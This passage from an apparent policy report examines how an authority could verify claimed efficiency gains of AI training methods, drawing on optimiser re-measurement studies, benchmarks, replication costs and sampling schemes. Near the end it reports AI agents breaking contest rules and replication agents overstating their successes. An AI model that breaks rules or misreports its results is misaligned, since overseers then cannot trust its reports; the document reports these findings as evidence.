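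The false readings in Gujarat also clustered just below the legal limit. Under the old system, 73% of the auditors' particulate readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of the repeat readings did. An authority could look for the same pattern in certificates of gain. If the limit were 1.5×, a large cluster between 1.4× and 1.5× would be suspicious. The cluster alone would not prove understatement, because some researchers might stop improving a method as it approached the limit. In Gujarat, plants might similarly have been cleaning up just enough to comply. Duflo and colleagues could reject that explanation only because they had independent readings, which did not cluster below the limit.

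Gain would be harder to audit than pollution, where a second reading takes only a visit and a laboratory analysis. It would also be harder to tell a lazy auditor from a dishonest one. A pollution auditor in Gujarat who skipped the measurements had to make up numbers, which a repeat reading could expose. An auditor of a training method can skip most of the tuning and still file a true report, so the client gets the low figure it wants at the lowest price.

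Random assignment and a central fund would remove the auditor's reason to please the client, but a flat fee would still reward doing as little tuning as possible. To address this, auditors' pay could depend on how their figures compare with a second, more thorough measurement, as Gujarat did with its repeat readings. An auditor who certified 1.43× would lose money if the second team reached 1.67×. This would work only if the second team was willing and able to search more widely. The number of people who could do this is limited. Scher estimates that there are plausibly thousands or tens of thousands of researchers relevant to frontier AI, and many of them work for the companies the auditors would be checking.

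### What AI laboratories measure about themselves

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much AI speeds up their own work, though they don't file certificates of gain today. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the company repeats with each new model. The model receives a program for training a small AI model and has to speed it up as much as it can, and the faster version must still pass the original tests of correctness. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3× in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52× in April 2026. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to reach 4×.

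These are gains in running speed, not compute-equivalent gains. Code can run much faster while its compute-equivalent gain stays at 1×, as with FlashAttention. To apply a limit on compute-equivalent gain to the 52× figure, a regulator would need to know how much of the speed-up came from doing fewer operations.

The same post includes less rigorous measures of productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic expects the true effect was somewhat lower. A typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic warned that this almost certainly overstates the improvement in productivity. To judge whether Claude's coding sessions had succeeded, Anthropic used a version of Claude itself.

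OpenAI's figures mostly concern how much its researchers use AI agents. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An AI classifier judged whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI calls its measurement efforts preliminary and mentions no outside check of the results, but it supports a legal requirement for companies to track such progress publicly. For now, outsiders depend almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information", according to *When AI Builds AI* by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

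METR (2026), an outside non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. The report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic based part of its case on a survey of how staff used the model. A low estimate of the model's abilities supported the company's case, just as a low gain would support an application for clearance.

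METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the small sample, the coarse answer options and the way Anthropic had framed the survey, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own evaluations of the model.

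Nothing in METR's summary suggests that Anthropic was dishonest, and the low estimate does not contradict the large speed-ups in the later post. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the risk report's claims do not cover Mythos Preview, the model behind the 52× result. But the review shows how an outsider can find weaknesses that a company missed or didn't correct. Anthropic voluntarily gave METR non-public material, and METR could test the finished model itself. Someone checking a training method might lack these advantages, and if the method is unpublished, the researchers might hold all of the evidence.

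### Personal signatures

The strongest form of self-certification would make named people personally liable for the figure. In US financial law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 is a model for this. Scher writes that it requires chief executives and chief financial officers to certify their company's financial reports every quarter, with criminal penalties for false statements. The Act also placed the auditors of public companies under a new oversight body. But Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

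Personal liability changes the deterrence condition because the person who signs receives only part of the benefit but bears all of their own penalty. Suppose filing low is worth 10 to the firm but only 1 to its head of research, who would regard a prison sentence as a loss of 20. With d at 0.5, the authority needs to check only 10% of certificates to deter the head of research, compared with 20% to deter the firm with a fine of 100. The firm could try to offset this with a bonus, but it would have to persuade the employee to commit a crime, and the payment might leave a record.

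Scher proposes that high-risk organisations periodically submit statements from at least five employees in different divisions that no restricted research is active or planned. For a certificate of gain, the signatories could instead declare that they know of no run showing a higher gain, and that they tuned the method as thoroughly as one they intended to use themselves. The first declaration would make it a crime to hide a better run. The second would cover researchers who deliberately stopped tuning early, although a prosecutor might struggle to prove what counts as thorough.

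Repeating the declaration every quarter would require researchers to report larger gains they find after the first certificate. If they certify 1.43× in March and find the better learning rate in May, then in June they must either disclose the gain of 1.67× or sign a false statement. Researchers get most of the benefit of an understated gain by using the better settings later, and once they do that, they can no longer claim they didn't know about them. Auditors could use logs of training runs to help establish what researchers knew and when. OpenAI already tracks the number of experiments per researcher and the computing resources that go to each class of model, so large laboratories could probably produce such records without much extra work.

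More signatories also mean more people who might report a false certificate. If five signatories knew about a hidden result and each had an independent 20% chance of reporting it, there would be a 67% chance that at least one did. In practice their decisions would not be independent, because they share an employer and perhaps a belief in the project. Signatories from distant divisions might be more willing to report, but they are less likely to know that somebody chose a poor learning rate. It would make sense to include some of the people who ran the experiments, even though they may have the most to lose if the project stops.

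Rewards could make reporting more likely, which would raise the chance of exposing a hidden result even if no checker could reproduce it. Scher points to a US programme that offers whistleblowers on financial misconduct 10–30% of the penalties the authorities collect and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

Scher considers multi-party attestations easy to introduce but ineffective against a highly competent adversary. An organisation determined to cheat can choose loyal signatories and keep everyone else away from the results. The threat of prosecution is also unlikely to deter staff at a state laboratory if their own government ordered the low figure. They would need another country's protection before they could safely speak, and Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

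## What independent re-measurement has found

Signed declarations and whistleblowers can reveal a better result only if somebody has already measured it, so an authority would also need checkers who repeat the measurement and do their own tuning. Researchers already do this for optimisers, the algorithms that update a model's parameters. Their work is the best available evidence of how far published gains differ from what outsiders find, and how much careful outsiders disagree with each other.

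### What happened to the claims of 2×

Most developers of large language models have used the optimiser AdamW. Many papers have proposed replacements, and *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026) lists ten whose developers reported a gain over AdamW. Most claims in the field fall between 1.4× and 2×, but nine of the ten on this list were 2× or more. Few developers of leading models had switched. The main exception was the developer of Kimi K2, a large Chinese model trained with a variant of the optimiser Muon.

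Wen and colleagues tested ten alternatives to AdamW or variants of it, five of them from that list. They trained models of 130 million, 300 million and 520 million parameters, then trained 1.2-billion-parameter models with AdamW and a few of the strongest alternatives. At each size they used one to eight times the "Chinchilla-optimal" amount of text, which is about 20 tokens per parameter. Earlier research found that ratio to be the best use of a fixed amount of compute.

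They spent most of their effort on tuning. For each optimiser, they started from settings close to those in the original paper. They changed one setting at a time, kept the new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and continued until no change helped. They tuned AdamW the same way as the other optimisers, searching over eight settings.

A full search of the settings at every scale would have taken too much compute, so the researchers ran one for only six combinations of model size and data. For six more, they searched only the settings whose best values changed with scale. They then fitted formulas to these 12 combinations and used them to choose settings for the largest models. To test the formulas, they ran a full search for AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, and the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best.

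They calculated each gain by fitting a curve of how AdamW's loss falls as the amount of text grows. If Muon reaches some loss with 10 billion tokens and the curve shows that AdamW would need 13 billion, the gain is 1.3×. Both models are the same size, so the ratio of tokens is almost the ratio of compute. It leaves out the extra calculation that some optimisers do at each step, which good implementations keep below 10%.

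No alternative gained more than 1.4× against the tuned baseline. The best ones, including Muon and Soap, gained roughly 1.3× to 1.4× in the smaller models. They treat each layer's parameters as a matrix instead of as separate numbers. At 1.2 billion parameters their gain fell to about 1.1×, and the resulting models did no better on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. An overhead close to 10% per step would cancel nearly all of a gain that small. A curve fitted to 16 runs predicts that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, though that is almost six times the size of the largest model tested.

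The main reason for the difference was a weak baseline. Several of the earlier papers took AdamW's settings from the 2020 GPT-3 recipe. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to 2× more efficient in a model of about 100 million parameters. A new optimiser could therefore show a 2× gain without being any better than well-tuned AdamW. Soap's developers were among the few who had tuned the baseline separately, and their claim of 1.4× was the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured.

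Under the illustrative limit of 1.5×, an authority that trusted the published figures would have restricted nine of the ten methods on the list. None of the methods that Wen and colleagues tested exceeded that limit. Self-certification might have improved accuracy here, since researchers who wanted to stay below the limit would have had good reason to tune AdamW properly.

### When careful checkers disagree

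Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, compared many of the same optimisers as Wen and colleagues and ranked them differently. They trained 2,900 models, the largest with 720 million parameters. At that size, AdEMAMix and MARS, which both modify how AdamW uses past updates, performed best. Wen and colleagues found that Muon outperformed MARS, and they did not test AdEMAMix.

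Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement largely to batch size, the amount of text a model processes between updates. Semenov and colleagues used batches of about 20,000 or 100,000 tokens in the experiments they tuned most heavily. Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000, partly because they had more chips to keep busy. Small batches make updates noisier, and MARS and AdEMAMix are designed to average out noise.

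This explanation fits AdEMAMix better than MARS. Semenov and colleagues report that MARS did poorly with batches of 16,000 tokens, improved a lot at 131,000, and came second at 262,000. If small batches had favoured MARS, its results should have worsened as the batches grew.

The other proposed cause, tuning, seems more convincing. Semenov and colleagues used batches of a million tokens for their larger models, so batch size no longer differed much between the studies. But they used learning rates of 0.001 to 0.002, carried over partly from smaller models, while Wen and colleagues found that 0.004 to 0.008 generally worked better at a similar size. Wen and colleagues also gave Muon a separate learning rate for the layers that represent individual words. They describe their comparison of the two studies as an initial investigation, so the cause isn't settled.

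Luck probably explains little of the difference. In *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, Sengupta (2026) trained small language models repeatedly from different random starting points. The loss had a standard deviation of about 0.004 across repeats, while switching from AdamW to Muon lowered it by 0.05 on average.

Some of the researchers who re-measured the gains had also helped develop methods they tested. Pagliardini was the lead developer of AdEMAMix, which did best in his own comparison. This doesn't mean the comparison was unfair, but an inventor may know how to tune a method better than someone else would. Three of the four researchers who conducted Wen and colleagues' study had helped develop Sophia, an optimiser with a claimed gain of 2×, but they reported that it gave no significant gain over AdamW in models below about 500 million parameters.

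A different ranking matters for a legal limit only if it moves a method across that limit. AdEMAMix might be such a case. *Survey of Optimizers* (Xu, 2026) reports that its developers trained a model with AdEMAMix on 101 billion tokens and matched an AdamW model trained on 197 billion. That is a gain of 1.95×, in a model slightly larger than any in the two comparisons. Semenov and colleagues confirm that AdEMAMix is good, but they rank methods by loss, so an official can't tell directly from their ranking whether the gain is above 1.5×.

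Checkers may not agree on what they are testing. Semenov and colleagues tried two versions of Muon, and the version that applied weight decay (a slight shrinking of the parameters at each step) to the whole model did much better at every size. A certificate for "Muon" would need to specify which version it covered.

### One protocol for all entrants

A shared protocol can remove many of these differences. AlgoPerf, a benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons, compares training algorithms on fixed hardware and models. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) describes its latest results, which cover 13 entries on nine tasks, including speech recognition, translation and language modelling. Entrants could choose the optimiser, the order of the training data and a batch size for each task, but had to keep all other settings the same across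 the nine tasks. An entry's score depended on how quickly it reached a target result compared with the fastest entry.

Schedule-Free AdamW came first. The runner-up was labeled AdEMAMix but was effectively a well-tuned AdamW. AdEMAMix adds a second, slower average of past updates. This entry phased that average in over 500,000 steps, but the tasks lasted at most about 113,000, so it never had much effect.

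An entry that did use the slow average came twelfth overall, but on language modelling it reached the target in 27% of the allotted time, against 38% for the baseline, making it about 1.4 times as fast. The overall ranking would badly mislead an official interested only in language models.

Two entries used Muon, and they got very different scores of 0.28 and 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. The lower one used a software framework called JAX and the higher one used PyTorch. To find the cause, Kasimbeg and colleagues changed one thing at a time:

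| Change to the lower-scoring Muon entry | Effect on score |
|---|---|
| Switching the framework from JAX to PyTorch | +0.012 |
| Dividing Muon's extra calculation among the chips | +0.017 |
| Using the settings from the higher-scoring entry | +0.109 |

Nearly 80% of the difference came from the settings. If the JAX entry had been the only one, outsiders might have concluded that Muon was a poor optimiser.

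The rules on tuning also affect the result. Kasimbeg and colleagues tried 100 combinations of settings for each of four optimisers and calculated an average speed across the nine tasks. Muon was slightly slower than NAdamW, a close relative of AdamW, when each used a single combination for every task (0.93 against 0.99), but clearly faster when each used the best combination for each task (1.97 against 1.51). Two national laboratories could therefore each follow a sensible protocol and reach opposite conclusions about which method is faster.

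### The same configuration on two machines

The same settings can produce different speed-ups on different machines, even when the machines are the same model. In *AutoTuneBench*, Chen (2026) studied how to measure the work of AI agents that tune the software for running trained language models. One configuration reduced the time for a task from 3,608 to 3,073 milliseconds, a speed-up of 1.174×. On another machine of the same model, the speed-up was 1.005×. Chen measured a separate baseline on each machine, so the second machine being slower overall would not explain the difference.

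This is a single-author preprint about running models, so it provides little evidence of how often such differences occur in training. A gain measured in FLOP should also depend less on the machine, because a program does roughly the same arithmetic on any machine. But a checker who estimates compute from hours of chip time could have the same problem. AlgoPerf partly avoids this by running every entry on the same type of hardware.

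In another of Chen's examples, the choice of baseline mattered much more than the choice of machine. A small program for a graphics chip was 10.6 times as fast as a naive first draft, but only 2.03 times as fast as the version from which the search had started. Measuring the gain against the naive draft is the same mistake as comparing a new optimiser with poorly tuned AdamW.

### What each kind of check would have caught

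Re-runs are the weakest check in most of these cases, as an older dispute illustrates. An optimiser called LARS had become the standard for training an image classifier quickly with very large batches. In *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check*, Nado, Shallue and colleagues (2021) first ran the published LARS code 50 times and got a median accuracy of 75.97%, above the target of 75.9%, so the published result was real. They then tuned a much older optimiser, Nesterov momentum, from scratch for the same number of training steps, and it also reached 75.97%.

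Sophia is a harder case because its developers had tuned the baseline's learning rate. The problem was that the code feeding text to the model did not fully shuffle it. On this partly ordered text, AdamW's best learning rate was much lower than normal. A checker who kept the code and searched again for the best learning rate would probably have confirmed the original gain. Writing a new program with proper shuffling would have shown that the gain depended on the order of the text.

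The table gives the likely result of each check. All the results except that of the second run on Chen's other machine are inferences from what the studies report.

| Case | Re-run | Re-measurement | Re-implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW baseline with a poor learning rate | Repeats the claimed gain | Finds the stronger baseline | Finds it only if the checker also retunes AdamW |
| Sophia's partly ordered text | Repeats the claimed gain | Probably repeats it | Finds the problem if the new code shuffles fully |
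| AdEMAMix entry that was really AdamW | Repeats the score | Finds the problem if the checker shortens the phase-in | Probably finds it, if the checker builds a working slow average |
| Muon's low score in JAX | Repeats the score | Recovers most of the difference | May give a higher score, without showing why |
| Configuration that gained 1.174× | Gives 1.005× on the second machine | May find settings that suit the second machine | Adds little |

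Re-implementation depends on a complete description of the method, although it looks strong in the table. Nado and colleagues found that LARS owed part of its speed to small details that are easy to leave out of a paper, such as exempting certain parameters from a penalty that keeps the others small. They found these details only because the benchmark required entrants to publish their code. A checker working from the paper alone could easily have missed them and wrongly concluded that LARS did not work.

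A supposedly identical method can also differ between software frameworks. In slides on the early rounds of MLPerf, a benchmark of training speed, Mattson (2020) reported that benchmarking with re-implementation was possible, but that optimisers varied between frameworks in ways that affected training.

Some errors call for a direct test of the code. During Sengupta's experiments, a bug let the model use information from the token it was supposed to predict, which made the loss falsely low. Re-running the program would have given the same result. Sengupta exposed the bug by changing later tokens and checking whether earlier predictions changed. The same test had missed the bug on smaller versions of the model, so a checker who tests only a small version to save money might miss it too.

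### How three benchmarks divide the work

MLPerf, AlgoPerf and a contest called the NanoGPT speedrun all publish measured training results, but they give different jobs to entrants and organisers.

Companies that enter MLPerf Training, which MLCommons also runs, measure their own results. They run the tests on their own machines and submit their code, logs and a description of the system. Under the rules in place in May 2024, a committee that includes a representative of every entrant then reviews the submissions. Entrants have about a week to object to each other's results, and any audit results are due by the same deadline.

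The committee tries to settle disputes by consensus. If it can't, each company has one vote, even on its own entry. MLCommons acknowledges that this relies on a balance of interests and does not avoid conflicts of interest. The committee can waive faults that change performance by less than 2% in total. Companies may also borrow each other's settings before the final results, which should reduce differences that come only from tuning. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require anyone who publishes an unreviewed result to state that MLCommons did not verify it.

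MLPerf would need different rules to measure a compute-equivalent gain, because its main category tests computer systems. A checking program compares each entry's learning speed with that of a reference version. Dell Technologies explains that this is meant to prevent entries from learning faster than the reference. In one language-model test from version 5.1, entrants could adjust only the batch size, learning rate and warm-up length, according to AMD. These restrictions make hardware easier to compare, but they gave entrants little reason to challenge LARS with another optimiser.

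AlgoPerf's first competition originally required entrants to report their own results, but MLCommons, the organiser, dropped this requirement and evaluated the entries itself. The published time is the median of five runs, and a missed target counts as infinite time. MLCommons requires entrants to automate any tuning for a particular task and account for it strictly, so they can't spend months tuning by hand and report only the final run.

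Even so, the organisers were not entirely separate from the entrants. The working group's chairs and their employers could enter but not win prize money. MLCommons awarded no prize in one of the two categories, partly because several competing entries had ties to the chairs. Members of the working group also submitted some of the 13 entries in the 2026 results. Government checkers could have similar ties.

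The NanoGPT speedrun is less formal. Entrants try to train a small language model to a set loss in the shortest time on eight H100s. Jordan's rules, published in the contest's public code repository, *modded-nanogpt*, forbid changes to the data and require an average loss of 3.28 or less. Anyone with the hardware can reproduce the current record with a few commands, and Jordan recommends a standard software package for precise timing.

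In the NanoGPT speedrun, each record becomes the baseline for the next attempt, so entrants have to beat the best known recipe instead of a convenient old one. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record fell from 45 minutes in 2024 to 3 minutes in January 2025, and later that year to 2 minutes 20 seconds. The post also describes a weakness of relying on volunteers, as updates waited for approval while the repository's owner was inactive.

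METR (2026) notes that Muon, one of the speedrun's contributions, has since been used to train large models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. But the speedrun's main contest would be a poor test of any single method's gain. Kasimbeg and colleagues point out that entrants can change the model and the optimiser together, and that the short runs may not predict the results of longer ones.

AI agents now take part too, and METR counted four recent contributions credited to them by April 2026. They could eventually make checking cheaper, but they still need supervision. When Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran agents on a version of the contest that fixes the model and data, its staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to ask what an agent was doing but sometimes because an agent had broken the rules.

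All three benchmarks rely on entrants trying to get the best result, while competitors and organisers look for reasons a good result might be wrong. Under a limit on gain, checkers would have to look for reasons a poor result might be wrong. Competitors with access to the method might be glad to do this, since a higher figure could stop a rival's project.

### Overstated gains are the wrong test

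Most of these corrections lowered an overstated gain. The checkers could make them because they knew how to improve AdamW, which researchers have used for years. To correct an understated gain, a checker has to improve the new method, which possibly only its inventors have used.

Researchers have had little reason to deliberately understate a gain, and there seems to be no comparable public record of them doing so. The chance d that a check exposes an understated gain is therefore unknown. The evidence on optimisers neither supports nor rules out the earlier assumption that d is 0.5.

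The closest parallel to a certificate that understates a new method's efficiency is the treatment of AdamW. Papers that used the GPT-3 recipe made AdamW look up to 2× less efficient than it was. Trying other learning rates was enough to reveal this, so a competent checker would probably catch researchers who had simply left the learning rate too low. But this only works if someone checks, and comparisons published in 2025 still used the weak recipe even though it was public.

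Researchers who wanted a low figure could get one by leaving a less obvious setting untuned. Kron, another optimiser in Wen and colleagues' study, needs a weight decay of about 0.5 to outperform AdamW, but the conventional value is 0.1. A researcher could keep 0.1, certify that Kron has no advantage, and defend the choice as standard practice. Wen and colleagues found the better value because they searched every setting, but a checker who retuned only the learning rate might have missed it.

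Poor settings are also easy to find. Kasimbeg and colleagues tried 100 combinations of settings for Muon, and 71 fell below their threshold for failure, as did 70 of the combinations for NAdamW. A few disappointing runs would therefore be weak evidence of a poor method or bad intent.

People have found and corrected some results that were low by accident. Chen discovered that a default length limit had cut off almost all of an AI model's replies in one set of tests, which made the model look much less capable than it was. The fault was visible in the logs but not in the test results. Chen had a reason to investigate, having wanted the system to work, whereas researchers seeking clearance would have a reason to accept the low result.

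An authority could estimate d with a trial before relying on it. One team would prepare certificates for methods with known gains, understating some of the gains by using poor but defensible settings. A second team would then re-measure all the gains without knowing which had been understated. If the second team exposed a quarter of the understated gains, d would be about 0.25, and with the earlier benefit of 10 and penalty of 100, the authority would have to check two certificates in five. Even this estimate of d would probably be too optimistic, because checkers may already know good settings for an established method but wouldn't know them for a new one.

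## What replication costs and how many results must be checked

An authority planning that trial, or any regular programme of checks, would have to pay for compute, skilled labour and security, and the checks could delay the researchers' work. For small results, the checkers' salaries cost far more than the compute. For the largest results, compute alone can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, which is a strong reason to check a sample instead of everything.

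### Compute in published experiments

The most useful data on compute come from Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, which catalogues 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models of 2024, and adds up the compute for the experiments in each original paper. About half of the innovations used less compute than training GPT-2 did, and a cap of 8 H100s would also have allowed about half. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at roughly $500,000, so 8 would cost about $250,000.

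To convert these figures into present prices, suppose that an H100 achieves 40% of its rated speed and rents for $2 an hour. Two dollars then buys about 1.4×10^18 FLOP. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used the same rental price in testing how well AI agents reproduce research.

| Innovation | Compute in the original paper | H100-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 1.76×10^19 FLOP | 12 | $25 |
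| Transformer | 4.0×10^19 FLOP | 28 | $56 |
| SwiGLU | 5.56×10^20 FLOP | 390 | $780 |
| DeepSeekMoE, a mixture-of-experts design | 1.19×10^23 FLOP | 84,000 | $167,000 |
| Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens at once | 3.85×10^23 FLOP | 270,000 | $541,000 |

Repeating the published experiments for all 36 innovations would cost about $2.1 million, and multi-token prediction would account for a quarter of that.

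Thirteen of the 36 are faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so their formal gain should be 1×, like FlashAttention's. A checker could confirm this by comparing outputs, without training a full model. The other 23 have a median cost of about $7,700 but an average of $86,000, so an authority that budgeted the median for each would soon run out of money.

### What the published figures leave out

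Barnett describes the totals as a lower bound on the compute that researchers used. Papers rarely report failed experiments, and they often leave later teams to show that a method still helps in larger models. The catalogue also leaves out innovations that companies kept secret. When METR interviewed two prolific contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun, both said they spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work.

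A checker already has the method and can skip the failed ideas, but still has to tune the method, which can take many more runs than the original paper reports. The cost of each run grows with model size and the amount of training data, because training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. In Wen and colleagues' study of optimisers, the smallest model had 130 million parameters, and training it on 2.6 billion tokens would take about 2×10^18 FLOP and cost about $3. Training the largest model, which had 1.2 billion parameters, on 192 billion tokens would take about 1.4×10^21 FLOP and cost about $1,900.

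Suppose a checker tunes eight settings one at a time, trying five values for each, and goes through the list twice. The 80 runs would cost about $230 with the smallest model and $155,000 with the largest, which helps explain why Wen and colleagues did most of their searching on smaller models. The $230 estimate is probably too low, because small models often use chips at less than the 40% efficiency assumed here.

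The cost of replication would double if the checker also tuned the baseline for every filing. An authority could avoid this by tuning one baseline thoroughly, publishing it and using it for all filings until it needed an update.

Hardware is not a serious obstacle at this scale. Wen and colleagues used 128 of Google's TPU v5 lite chips, which they consider roughly equivalent to 12 H100s, and they believe Semenov and colleagues worked mainly with one to eight H100s. Renting 12 H100s for a full year would cost about $210,000.

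### Labour, delay and security

METR values the time of a junior AI researcher at $150 an hour. At that rate, two weeks of a checker's time costs $12,000, which is more than the compute cost of the published experiments behind 24 of Barnett's 36 innovations.

Two weeks may not be enough. METR estimates that speedrun contributors need around 16 hours of work to cut the record by 1%. In the running example, the checker must cut the method's requirement from 7×10^20 to 6×10^20 FLOP, or about 14%. At the speedrun's rate, this would take about 230 hours and cost $34,000. A checker who only had to correct a poor learning rate would probably finish much sooner, because speedrun contributors are improving a recipe that others have already tuned heavily. But finding a setting that only the inventors understand could take longer.

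Delay may cost the researchers more than the check costs the authority. If five researchers had to wait a month for clearance, the lost time would be worth $120,000 at the same rate. More chips would shorten the wait. A run of 10^22 FLOP takes 18 days on 16 H100s but just over two days on 128. The authority could also let researchers continue during the check. Honest teams would then lose little, but a method later found to exceed the limit might already have spread. A reasonable compromise would be to give provisional clearance only to small experiments.

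Security adds the cost of vetted staff, guarded machines and records of who saw what. For large training runs, Scher and colleagues propose giving officials supervised access to the data, logging that access and forbidding inspectors to remove storage devices. The cost of similar precautions for replication would be mostly fixed, so a few shared laboratories should be cheaper per check than many small ones.

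### Permission to test at scale

Checks may also become more expensive over time. Barnett found that experiment compute grew 2.53× a year (95% confidence interval 1.86× to 3.38×), excluding innovations that needed almost no compute. Computing performance per dollar improved by about 1.3× a year, so the cost of these experiments nearly doubled annually. If the growth in compute continued, the median experiment would reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028 and cost $1.4 million at the prices used here.

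A halt would probably break the trend. Barnett expects researchers with little compute to run smaller experiments and to stop unpromising ones earlier. They might also look for innovations that need less compute to develop.

The 2028 figure happens to match the level above which MIRI's draft agreement prohibits training. Barnett's figure is the total for all the experiments in a paper, whereas the ban applies to each training run. But Scher and colleagues define a training run to include "large-scale hyperparameter searches" (searches for good settings). Officials could therefore count a checker's whole search as one run, and a thorough check of a typical 2028 result might need an exemption.

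Checkers would face a more immediate legal problem above 10^22 FLOP. The draft requires both American and Chinese inspectors to approve any run above that level, and it forbids runs that use a method not yet on the whitelist of approved techniques. Officials need evidence before they add a new method, but that evidence might come only from the forbidden runs. Cost isn't the obstacle, because one run at 10^22 FLOP would cost about $14,000.

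The draft allows exceptions for safety evaluations, medical technology and other activities that the head of the agreement's technical body considers safe. The United States or China could veto any exception. Drafters could list replication as another example and state that checkers may use techniques outside the whitelist. Otherwise, evaders could test a method at larger scales than checkers can, since 16 unmonitored H100s could perform about 2×10^23 FLOP in a year.

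### How many filings to check

Nuclear inspectors face a similar sampling problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, and its inspectors can't measure every container in a large store. They use a standard approximation to decide how many to check:

n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/r))

Of N certificates of gain filed, r understate the gain, and the authority accepts a chance β of missing all r. If it picks n filings at random, each understated one has a chance of about 1 − n/N of being left out of the sample, and the chance that all r are left out is about (1 − n/N)^r. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/r)).

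Suppose five of N = 200 filings understate the gain, and the authority accepts a 10% chance of missing all five. It must then check about n = 74 filings, assuming a check always exposes an understated gain. If a check does so only half the time (d = 0.5), each understated filing escapes with probability 1 − 0.5n/N, and n doubles to about 148.

If d is below about 0.37, checking every filing once is not enough. If d is 0.25, an authority that checks all 200 still has a 24% chance of missing all five. It could give each filing it checks to two teams. If the teams' chances of success were independent, d would rise to 0.44, and the authority would need to check 169 filings, for a total of 338 checks. In practice both teams might know the same tricks and miss the same settings, in which case the second team would add less.

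These samples are designed to catch at least one understated filing. Deterrence can require fewer checks. With d at 0.5, the earlier penalty example required checking one filing in five, or 40 out of 200. But deterrence works only if researchers respond to the expected penalty.

At the average compute cost of $86,000 plus two weeks of labour per check, 74 checks would cost about $7.3 million and 148 about $14.6 million. These estimates are rough because a checker might run far fewer or far more experiments than the original paper did.

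The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a weapon. If each container holds 2 kilograms, somebody would have to empty four, so inspectors can set r at 4. But a single training method could be dangerous on its own, and r would then have to be 1. With 200 filings and the same 10% risk, the authority would have to check 180 of them, even if every check worked perfectly.

The number of checks needed depends more on the share of filings with understated gains than on the total number of filings. If five of 2,000 filings are understated, 738 must be checked for a 90% chance of catching at least one. If 50 are understated, 90 checks are enough for the same chance, although most of the 50 would still go undetected.

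### Sampling by risk

An authority could check the most suspicious filings first. Warning signs might include a figure just below the limit, a narrow search for good settings, or a presentation to investors that claims a larger gain than the filing. The authority should also prioritize new architectures, because their gains may grow with scale, so an understated figure could do more harm.

Suppose that 40 of the 200 filings look suspicious, and that four of the five understated gains are among them. The authority has money for 74 checks, so it checks all 40 suspicious filings and picks 34 of the other 160 at random. With d at 0.5, the chance of missing all five is about 6%. If it had chosen all 74 at random, the chance would have been 36%.

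This advantage disappears if researchers learn what looks suspicious. They could, for example, certify 1.2× instead of 1.45× and describe a wide search over settings that don't matter. If all five understated gains are among the 160 ordinary filings, the same plan misses all of them 57% of the time. A mixed sample is still sensible, but the authority should keep its criteria secret, change them periodically and choose a large part of the sample at random. The random part would also show whether the warning signs predict understated gains.

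### Could AI agents do the checking?

AI agents can already attempt replications cheaply, but they are not yet reliable. Salunkhe and colleagues asked four agents to reproduce one result from each of 100 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference. The best agent reproduced 41% of the results when the original researchers had released their code, data and trained models. The best rate fell to 27% when the agent had to train the model itself, and to 15% when it also had to write the code. An attempt cost $12.21 on average, or $66 for each confirmed success.

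People do better at the hardest version of this task. Salunkhe and colleagues cite an earlier effort that reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) without the original code, though the comparison is rough because the papers were different. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), the best agent in early 2025 scored 27% on a subset of PaperBench, an older test that gives partial credit, and human experts scored 41% on the same subset.

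Salunkhe and colleagues left out the Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, so stronger agents may do better. But even their largest tasks had a budget of 96 H100-hours, about a fortieth of the median compute for the 23 innovations in Barnett's catalogue that change the mathematics. Agents succeeded in one of 48 attempts at these tasks and used only 6% of the available compute. They often stopped early, a serious fault in a checker that is supposed to keep looking for a better result.

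The agents' reports were also unreliable. They claimed 128 successes, but a separate AI model that inspected their logs confirmed only 73. One agent claimed 43 but had 10, and another claimed 19 but had 27. An authority that used such agents to replicate results would have to check their reports too.

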